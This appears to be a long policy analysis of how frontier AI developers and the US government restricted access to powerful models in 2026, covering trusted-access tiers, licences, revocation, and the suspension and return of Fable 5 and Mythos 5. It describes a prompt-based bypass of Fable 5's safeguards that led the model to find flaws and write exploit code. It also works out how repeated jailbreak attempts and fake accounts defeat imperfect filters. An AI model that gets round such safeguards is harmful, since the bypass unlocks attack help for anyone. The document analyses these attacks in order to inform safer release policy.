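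Safeguards that apply to everyone make a model less useful, and comparing the paired models gives some idea of how much. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The underlying model was the same, so the safeguards probably account for most of the difference. Anthropic has been trying to reduce this effect, and expected users of its programming tool to see about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5.

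Separate tiers let a developer keep strict safeguards for the public without stopping legitimate work, but they leave vetted users with less protection against their own mistakes. The developer also has to keep reconsidering which models need tiers as its ordinary models improve. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the general-purpose Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, with safeguards switched off. The restricted Mythos 5.1, released earlier, scored 61.7%. Anthropic now applies its security tiers to Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, since guarding Mythos alone would achieve little.

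### Research on a model that stays with its developer

Some research requires more than sending a model prompts and reading its replies. A scientist may want to examine what happens inside the model as it produces a reply, or alter the model and see how its behaviour changes. OpenAI could support this kind of work with GPT-2 by giving partners the model and relying on a contract.

Shevlane proposes that researchers instead send their analysis to the developer as a program. The developer runs it on the model and returns the results, much as a health authority might let scientists calculate statistics from medical records they never see. The University of Texas team that fine-tuned GPT-2 to study detection could in principle have worked this way on OpenAI's servers. The arrangement protects against careless storage and deliberate leaks because the researcher never holds a copy of the weights.

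The results may still reveal something about the model, so the developer has to limit how much each job returns. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If each job can return at most one megabyte, a researcher would need at least 200,000 jobs to copy all the weights, which makes copying them impractical. But even a small amount of information about the model's design could help a competitor, and a strict limit would rule out some useful research.

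Remote analysis has a different weakness for the researcher, who has to trust the developer. The developer sees what the researcher is investigating and could run the analysis on a different version of the model. It can also turn down studies it doesn't like, which makes outside scrutiny less valuable. Shevlane thinks governments could eventually require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them.

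He also suggests special logins that give researchers deeper access than paying customers get, and access to copies of the model saved at different points in its training. Researchers could use those copies to study when a dangerous ability first appeared, which they couldn't do with the finished weights alone.

### Licences and locks for models that leave the server

Hosting is not always possible. A self-driving car cannot depend on a constant internet connection, and some organisations will not send their data to anyone. If the model has to run on the recipient's own computer, the developer can restrict it with a licence or by technical means.

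A licence can allow research but forbid commercial use, or allow most uses and forbid a list of harmful ones. Licences work best on companies that have lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect. Such a company may avoid a forbidden use even if nobody is checking, because a customer or a former employee could later expose the violation. A licence also gives the developer grounds to sue or to demand that a website take down a copy.

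A licence like the GPT-2 agreement cannot stop someone determined to break it, and people who downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights had never agreed to Meta's terms. A licence that forbids fraud also does little to deter someone already willing to break the law against fraud. Licences are mainly useful for restricting legal uses that the developer considers unsafe, and for recipients who would rather comply than argue.

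Technical locks are meant to restrict even people who ignore licences. Shevlane describes methods for training a model so that it performs well only with a secret key, which the developer can store in protected hardware. A thief who copies the file without the key gets a model that works badly. Weights encrypted this way also resist fine-tuning, and a key that expires would give the developer a way to revoke access. Another method adds weights that leave normal performance unchanged but make the model fail if anyone alters them.

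These locks protect better against theft than against misuse by an approved user, who has a working key and can misuse the model without the developer seeing. A skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware may also eventually recover the model. Shevlane calls structured access on users' own machines "an uphill struggle". The research he cites dates from 2018 to 2021, so it does not show how well such methods would protect the much larger models of 2026.

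### The cybersecurity programmes of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic combine several of these controls in standing trusted-access programmes. OpenAI began with a pilot in February 2026, which *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* calls an "identity and trust-based framework". OpenAI later added tiers and models trained for security work, and the programme is now part of Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. The table shows the tiers as of autumn 2026.

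| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals in defensive work, such as malware analysis, on GPT-6 Sol and some other models | GPT-6 Astra usually keeps its standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other large organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra; specialised Cyber models for advanced security testing | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
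| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Authorised high-risk testing of those systems | Up to 25 users; review with the US government |

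The public and restricted versions of GPT-6 Astra differ in much the same way as Fable and Mythos. Anyone with ordinary access gets Astra with standard safeguards, and approved Red organisations can switch on a setting that makes it refuse less. OpenAI is stricter with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A Blue user in a Red-approved organisation can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra but needs Red for GPT-6.2 Astra. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval for any tier.

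OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on by default, even after approving the use of relaxed ones. An administrator has to enable the relaxed safeguards for particular people or projects, and the user has to select them for the task. This is a sensible way to prevent accidents, because the standard safeguards still apply when an employee asks for help with a spreadsheet.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. A customer that uses zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing. Automated checks on Daybreak users can still block a request, slow it down or pass it to another model. Anthropic requires data retention throughout its programme unless an organisation has an exemption.

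Both companies also restrict what approved users can pass on. OpenAI does not let them build Daybreak into products for their own customers. Anthropic will consider a security firm that wants to use its model for clients if the firm's staff operate the model and the clients see only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It says it considers whether a recipient might divert the model to other uses or come under legal pressure to hand over access. OpenAI's published summary of its GPT-2 agreement with earlier partners includes no comparable test of what might happen after approval.

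Recipients can lose access in several ways. An individual loses Daybreak approval by switching off the required account security or moving to a plan that does not qualify. They may then have to verify their identity again, with no guarantee of regaining approval. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also removes organisations that serve customers without permission. If an organisation on Anthropic's console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until it is back within the limit.

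Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Two days is enough to confirm someone's identity and read a description of their work, but hardly enough to investigate their intentions seriously. That may be acceptable for the lowest tier, where the extra capabilities are less dangerous and monitoring continues.

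Participants in Google's Fairwind programme use Gemini models to find and fix flaws, a purpose similar to Project Glasswing's. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes early access to advanced models for governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other defenders that the company considers a high priority. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* includes some cloud customers and security firms as well. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model in September 2026.

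### Access for biologists

Biology needs different vetting because a legitimate user is more likely to be a laboratory than a security team. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company opened it in September to eligible organisations worldwide. A subscription alone does not give access. Eligible organisations are mainly those with business agreements, though laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate plan.

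Applicants for OpenAI's trusted access in biology must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the institution's behalf. OpenAI also expects the research to fit the institution's mission. That helps because a request to study dangerous viruses makes much more sense from a vaccine institute than from an advertising agency, but the test would not expose a malicious scientist at the vaccine institute.

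OpenAI also gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its general services through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The company says it considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before approving access. The laboratory's precautions matter because a model's advice becomes dangerous only when someone has the materials and equipment to act on it.

Anthropic's programme is newer. Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, so Anthropic and the US government have set up the Life Sciences Verification Program to give researchers access to Mythos. It had enrolled its first participants by September. Anthropic relaxes only the safeguards that hinder professional life sciences research. Its security programme likewise relaxes only those that block security work, so a penetration tester does not gain access to advanced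 biology. Mythos users in both programmes are subject to 30-day data retention by default.

Keeping the domains separate reduces the damage that any one bad approval can do, as long as the model stays hosted.

### What revocation can and cannot do

A developer that hosts its model can revoke access to it, as Anthropic did on a large scale when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But the developer has to know that something is wrong first. The group that reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview without permission had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it.

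Short-lived credentials limit this problem a little, because they expire even if nobody notices a theft. Anthropic lets Defense Access users connect their software to the model with digital keys that last at most seven days, though it will accept these keys only until 15 December 2026. If someone steals a seven-day key at a random moment in its life, it will work for another three and a half days on average. That is much better than a key that never expires, but the thief can still do a lot of damage with a fast model in that time.

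Even when a developer hosts a model, people can sometimes get it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, which is known as a jailbreak. Anthropic ran its own tests of the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, commissioned tests from two outside organisations and had the company Gray Swan run automated ones. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This is encouraging, and better than a developer's word alone, but Anthropic published the conclusion itself, and a limited number of testers cannot try everything the public will.

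Suppose that a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests, and that each attempt is independent. Someone who can try 100 times has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 3%. If the same person has 100 fake accounts, each good for three attempts, it rises to 95%. An imperfect safeguard can therefore be strong when the developer also monitors use and checks identities, and weak when it does neither. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and can share a success with others. On the other hand, the developer can learn too. Once it discovers a weakness in a hosted model, it can correct it for every user at once. But if thieves stole the weights from the developer's own servers, they would escape all of its hosted controls together.

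A user whose account is closed keeps the answers already received, so the value of revocation depends on whether the harm requires continued use of the model. Suppose a fraud ring steals $10,000 a day with the model's help, and the developer takes 20 days to notice and one more to close the account. The loss is $210,000, whereas with downloaded weights it would keep growing. But if the ring needed the model only on the first day, to write software it can run without further help, closing the account on day 21 would not reduce the loss.

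## Who decides who gets access, and who is left out?

OpenAI chose the institutions that studied GPT-2 before its full release, and Anthropic announced its own list of partners when it launched Project Glasswing. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions. Within four weeks it had offered to help developers choose early recipients, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to limit a planned public launch.

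### The order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

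The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

Press accounts differ from the order on when the government gets access. *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the government would have access for up to 30 days before a broader release. The order itself puts this period before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, because the order sets no limit on how long those partners can have a model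 before the public does. If they had it for 45 days after the government's 30, the public would get it 75 days after the government did.

An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, said the cut to 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. That is plausible if officials examine a model while its developer is still testing it. Sacks also understood the order to cover only large advances in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not routine updates.

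### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government directed it to suspend both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

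The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's action as a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018; the department did not rely on the executive order. US export law can treat showing a technology to a foreigner in California as an export, so the directive could apply to people inside the country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the directive. Most of what outsiders know about its wording therefore comes from Anthropic. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

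Anthropic explained the cause more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

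If that is right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 had given anyone a dangerous new ability. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Officials could reasonably have worried about what else the method might unlock, since only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. A suspension was also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid.

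A rule about nationality was a poor answer to that worry, because the bypass would work just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The rule also shut out foreign defenders. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that on 14 June more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk.

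Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law, with clear rules, and based on technical facts. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones, because none of them can yet build a model that resists every bypass. This is a persuasive objection to a general rule, but it doesn't settle whether a short suspension was reasonable while officials looked into the report.

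### How the models came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, reserved the right to change the terms. The partners were about 100 American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on policy for security researchers.

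The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. Officials could check 100 named organisations but not the public, so this order seems odd only if the danger lies in the model alone. They lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after they lost access.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised the government computing power, staff to help with testing, and earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. In his public explanation, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the classifier, the promises or a second look at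 the evidence changed the government's mind.

### Twenty partners for GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, including the flagship Sol, on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it had to start with a limited preview for about 20 organisations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the organisations as government-approved and notes that OpenAI did not disclose their names or types.

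Whether the government approved the partners is less certain. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that their participation "has been shared with the government". The Next Web (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's wording doesn't establish that officials had a veto, but it is compatible with that report, because a company that sends officials a list may also be waiting for them to object. The Mythos 5 case is clearer, since Lutnick wrote that he himself had determined that the safeguards were good enough to let partners in.

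OpenAI took part but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Yet it also gave a safety reason for a phased release, acknowledging that its tests could not capture every way of using a model. In those tests, Sol had found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but had not produced a complete working attack. OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. These reasons are hard to reconcile with Altman's complaint, unless OpenAI had planned a different kind of phased release.

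The administration cleared a wide launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, after a 13-day preview.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A small number of Glasswing partners | Not released |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic | Not released |
| 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | About 100 US organisations | About 20 partners |
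| 1 July | Public | Restored for US organisations; others still awaiting approval | About 20 partners |
| 9 July | Public | Restricted | Public |

### Was any of this voluntary?

Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about how voluntary the June order was. In an article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Frazier and a co-author called its vetting provision "conspicuously hands-off". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had in fact created an involuntary pre-approval system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

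Both readings are partly right, because the government used two different powers. Cooperation under the order is voluntary, while export controls are binding. A company that declines a request under the order knows that the government also has export controls. The Center for American Progress thinks that OpenAI must have taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is likely, but fear cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. Lawfare reports that OpenAI promised early access within days of the order's signing, and that Altman said the order "gets the balance right".

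### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but the government did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details. Officials went over the framework with some of those companies on 4 August. The order had called for a framework designed with developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting.

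Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score below the threshold. That reason does not seem to apply to the rules on confidentiality, partner selection or appeals. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

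This secrecy makes the later releases of 2026 hard to interpret. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain American organisations in September, the company could have been acting out of its own caution, under the framework or on a separate instruction.

The government's next public step was a one-page accord on internal controls and audits, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for independent board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns who should get a model early.

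### Developer, government or independent body

A simple calculation helps to explain why it matters who decides. Suppose that admitting an honest applicant prevents harm worth B, that admitting a dishonest one causes harm worth H, and that p is the chance that the applicant is dishonest. Admission does more good than harm if

(1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently p < B / (B + H).

If B is $1 million and H is $99 million, the right decision is to admit anyone with less than a 1% chance of being dishonest. But a developer also earns money from its customers and would pay for only part of the damage from an attack. If it adds $1 million of revenue to the benefit and counts only a tenth of the harm, its limit rises to about 17%. A government might count all of the harm but only the tenth of a foreign defender's benefit that reaches its own citizens, which would lower its limit for that defender to about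 0.1%. The developer and the government could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same applicant even if they agreed on the chance that the applicant was dishonest.

Developers have practical advantages in deciding who gets access, because they know their models best, can watch how recipients use them, and can add or remove a recipient quickly. But they also have commercial reasons to favour some recipients over others. Critics suspected such a motive when OpenAI cut off Cursor.

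A government can use secret intelligence about attackers and apply the same rule to competing companies. Unlike company executives, it also answers to voters. OpenAI has called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, arguing that democratic governments should make such decisions. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* adds that compulsory testing would suit large, well-funded companies like OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley also wants compulsory reviews, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, told Roll Call (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026) that voluntary reviews are not enough to deal with models like Mythos.

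The main danger is that officials might use access to reward friends and punish opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly treating the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. It also points to the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic, which began months before the June directive. Neither point is evidence that politics decided the Fable case, and the Center concedes that the government's action may have been legitimate. But when the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell an honest decision from a vindictive one. The Center therefore wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

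An independent panel would have no sales or elections to worry about, so it might come closer to the 1% limit in the example. Shevlane has proposed one version, a hosting service where experts decide on access. The panel would still depend on developers for facts about the model and on governments for intelligence about threats, and it could be too slow when defenders have only a few months. It might do better hearing appeals from applicants, such as hospitals, that a developer or government has turned down, since people who can act fast would still make the first decision.

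### The people left out

Foreign users were the most obvious losers in June. When about 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back, Anthropic was still asking the government to approve the rest of its partners, including those abroad. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Outsiders share some of the benefits, because a flaw that an American partner finds in Linux gets fixed for everyone who installs the update. But the partners have little reason to search a Polish hospital's patient-records software for flaws.

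Small companies complain instead that firms that were not at the August briefing have to decide whether to join a process whose terms they haven't seen. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' warnings that the government may be deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition from both left and right that wants the framework published, and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Nvidia, a large company whose chief executive supports open models, did have staff at the August meetings.

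Independent researchers who are left out cannot check what developers and officials claim. During GPT-5.6's preview, nobody outside the process could test the model or ask the unnamed partners what they had found. Researchers also could not test Fable 5 for 19 days, even though the dispute was about how well its safeguards worked. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. That is useful evidence, but the center is part of the department that had imposed the controls, and its finding was reported by the company that wanted the controls lifted.

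Defenders outside the chosen group may suffer most, because attackers often look for the least protected target. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations rarely have the staff to apply for a trusted-access programme or act on a long list of flaws, so an invitation alone would not help them much.

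### Does restriction concentrate power?

Giving selected organisations early access to a powerful model could concentrate power in two ways. Those organisations, which tend to be large already, can secure their systems and improve their products before anyone else. Whoever chooses them also gains influence over everyone who wants access. The ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from a research centre that generally favours free markets, warns that even voluntary review could favour established firms and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

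Supporters of restriction can reply that the advantage is temporary and that many of its benefits reach other people. Apple's and Microsoft's customers are safer if those companies fix their software first, and starting with the most widely used systems protects the most people. Publishing everything at once also shifts some power to criminals.

This reply works better for GPT-5.6 than for Mythos, because a 13-day head start is unlikely to change which companies succeed, whereas the Mythos models have stayed restricted since April. Exclusion is well documented in the directive against foreigners, the American-only return of Mythos 5 and the unpublished framework, but this evidence doesn't show its effects, including how much business the early recipients gained and whether those left out suffered more attacks.

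### The case for open models at the frontier

On 12 June, users of Fable 5 lost access within hours because of a letter they had never seen. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines would have kept it. This gives a foreign hospital or government a strong reason to prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody can switch off. Open weights also let researchers study a model without asking permission, and let small firms build on it without being on an access list.

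In Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7, whose developer Moonshot AI publishes its models' weights, could find the flaws that had led to the suspension of Fable 5. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore took a tool away from defenders without keeping that particular ability from attackers.

The argument is weaker for abilities that open models do not yet have. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5, defenders who were denied access could have used it, but so could every attacker, permanently and without safeguards. An open release does the least harm when defenders have already fixed the flaws the model can find. Open-source maintainers were patching only about 3% of the flaws reported to them each month, so attackers would have had many left to exploit.

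A lag between closed and open models is a rough compromise between the two positions. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated for cybersecurity, defenders get some time to prepare, and the people left out eventually get the capability without needing anyone's approval. But this depends on developers continuing to publish strong models and on governments continuing to let them. The June order disclaims any power to license publication, though officials discussed open-source models at the August meetings. If they restricted those models too, people left off a list of trusted partners could go without the capability for much longer than a few months.

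## Why are so few release options tested before they are needed?

Testing a release option means finding out whether the arrangement for giving people access to a model works, which is different from testing what the model can do. AISI tested what Mythos Preview could do by having it carry out simulated attacks. To test a release option, somebody might apply for access under a false name, lend a login to a colleague, or report a stolen key at night and time how long the developer takes to cancel it. They would also have to count the honest applicants the developer turned away, since any developer can keep out impostors by refusing everybody.

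A good result on a test of a model's capabilities is little evidence about how well its access restrictions will work, and vice versa. Mythos Preview's results in AISI's simulations showed how well it could attack a network, but no score on such a test could have shown whether outsiders would be able to use the model, as they reportedly did from the day Anthropic announced it.

Tests of safeguards cover only part of a release option. The testers who looked for jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 were testing its classifiers, which determine what the public can get from the model. But their work could not show whether the right people were getting Mythos 5.1, or how quickly Anthropic would notice if the wrong people were.

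### What institutions test now

Most existing tests assess the model rather than the options for releasing it. The large developers' safety frameworks set levels of dangerous capability and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. The classified tests that the US government ordered in June 2026 measure hacking ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation went a little further by testing Fable 5's safeguards.

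The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes staged access, such as limiting an API to vetted users, among possible safety measures. Under the code, safety measures should also withstand deliberate attack. Its examples of attacks are jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, which target the model rather than the vetting process, although the standard could be read as a reason to test vetting with false applicants.

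Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) includes a checklist for developers that offer a leading model through restricted access, and it covers more of this release option than most such documents. Under the checklist, developers should try to break into their own systems to find ways the model could leak, check users' identity or eligibility, limit the volume of requests, and regularly review how well these controls work. They should also write down criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a model. The checklist does not include rehearsing a suspension or testing before launch whether an impostor could pass the identity check. For help with evaluating models and new risks, it refers developers to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

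The checklist also recommends a limited external release before full deployment, but mainly to study the model's effects. A developer could follow this advice and learn a lot about its model without learning whether the recipients had kept their logins safe. Partnership on AI calls this kind of gradual release "an emerging and less-explored guardrail" and expects practices to change as people learn how effective it is.

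In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. If the companies let them see enough, these evaluators could examine vetting records and measure how long it takes to withdraw access, which people without inside access can't do.

### What OpenAI learned from sharing GPT-2

OpenAI encountered many of the practical problems in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* ends with three recommendations for AI developers and researchers.

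OpenAI wanted better frameworks for making trade-offs, because it had struggled to weigh the benefits and harms of GPT-2 before publishing it. It also wanted what it called infrastructure for distributed risk analysis, meaning legal and technical arrangements that let outside researchers study a model without a premature release. Finally, it wanted developers to talk to one another more, and encouraged laboratories to experiment with ways of doing so. Before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories would soon publish something similar, and afterwards it mostly failed to find out how far attempts to replicate the model had progressed.

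OpenAI had found no standard way of sharing models, and it listed three unsolved problems:

- Scalability: OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement in detail, which would be impractical with hundreds of recipients.
- Security: more partners meant a greater chance that the model would get out early.
- Fairness: private sharing could harm researchers with little computing power, and a developer with commercial interests might have a conflict of interest when it chose its partners.

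All three problems persisted in 2026. Demand slowed Anthropic's decisions on Red Team Access, outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, and smaller firms complained about a process whose terms they could not read. Solving these problems in advance would have required testing different arrangements and comparing them, which OpenAI's report on four partnerships could not do.

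OpenAI's list cites *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, a 2019 paper by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone about research on generating and manipulating video, audio, images and text. They took no position on when researchers should withhold such work, but suggested creating institutions and systems to support release practices that would otherwise be burdensome and prone to error. A research group that has to invent its own application form and contract for staged release will probably do it badly or decide not to bother. The Grover team had made a similar complaint.

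### A field of research that hardly existed

In 2021 Girish Sastry responded to a report on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. In a commentary published by the Stanford research centre CRFM, he wrote that there may be "a vast and underexplored design space of release options". He saw room for research on how companies deploy models, alongside the existing research on the models themselves.

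Some of Sastry's suggestions concern design. A system could have layers of trust, so that an auditor sees more of the model than an ordinary customer does. Developers might run the most trusted part on a user's own hardware. If a model turned out to have separable parts with different skills, developers could give a user only some of them.

Sastry also gave a clear early description of how to test a release option. He proposed that a red team (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) look for ways around any licences or professional norms meant to stop auditors from misusing their access. He thought universities were well placed to help because, in computer security, academic prototypes had often led to practical systems.

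Solaiman reported in 2023 that discussions of safe release still had "no standards body or default convener". She proposed a new third-party organisation to bring people together, partly because a company that assesses its own releases has a conflict of interest. She also argued that experts should begin work while the risks were still low, since studying weaker models first could help people prepare for stronger ones. Her example was research on extremist text, which found that GPT-3 had much greater potential for misuse than GPT-2.

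The repeated warnings came partly from a small circle of people who read one another's drafts. Miles Brundage, who helped write the GPT-2 report, also gave feedback on Sastry's commentary, Solaiman's paper, and the proposals from Partnership on AI and Stanford. Four publications are therefore weaker evidence of a broad consensus than they appear to be. The warnings may still be right, and people who had tried to share a model were in a good position to notice what was missing.

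### What became of the Partnership on AI's norms

OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a discussion of publication practices in March 2019 and began a project together that June. By November, some Partnership members were trying out processes based on the project. Salesforce used one when it published its language model CTRL, and Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon consulted a steering committee about the design of a contest for detecting faked video.

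Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* set out many of the intermediate options. A research group could delay publication until safeguards were ready, release in stages, or wait for an outside event, such as another group nearing the same result. It could also announce a release date, or only a date for reconsidering the decision. Some options limited the audience to trusted collaborators or approved applicants. The organisation warned that vetting an audience and enforcing restrictions on use would be difficult, and offered to coordinate "community discussions and experiments".

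Its main recommendations came out in May 2021 in Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. There were six, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. For example, Partnership on AI encouraged researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work and asked journals to set up a separate review for risky papers. None of the six covered how a company should choose early users for a commercial model. Partnership on AI acknowledged that much more work was needed on products, and encouraged companies to help pilot procedures for deploying them.

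The white paper also considered an advisory body for risky AI research. The United States has one for biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which it created after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. Partnership on AI thought it "would be preferable not to wait for an equivalent trigger event for AI". But it was unsure how well the American board worked, because the board had once recommended removing parts of a study, then reversed itself after the researchers revised the manuscript.

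Attention to staged release grew, but it is not clear that experiments kept pace. Partnership on AI's *Model Deployment Guidance*, published in October 2023, recommended staged releases and restricted access for the most advanced models until their developers had demonstrated adequate safeguards. The checklist published a year later described the same kind of measure as "less-explored". In August 2026, the newest post on Partnership on AI's web page for this work, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, was from November 2024. The organisation may have continued the work under another name, but the work listed on that page appears to have stopped more than a year before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

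AI conferences experimented more. NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to write about the broader impact of their research in 2020 and introduced a checklist covering similar questions in 2021. In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, Srikumar et al. (2022) called for more experiments with review processes and more research on their effects. Conferences could try a rule on one year's papers and change it for the next, but they had little influence over who could use the models on a company's servers.

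### The Stanford proposal for a review board

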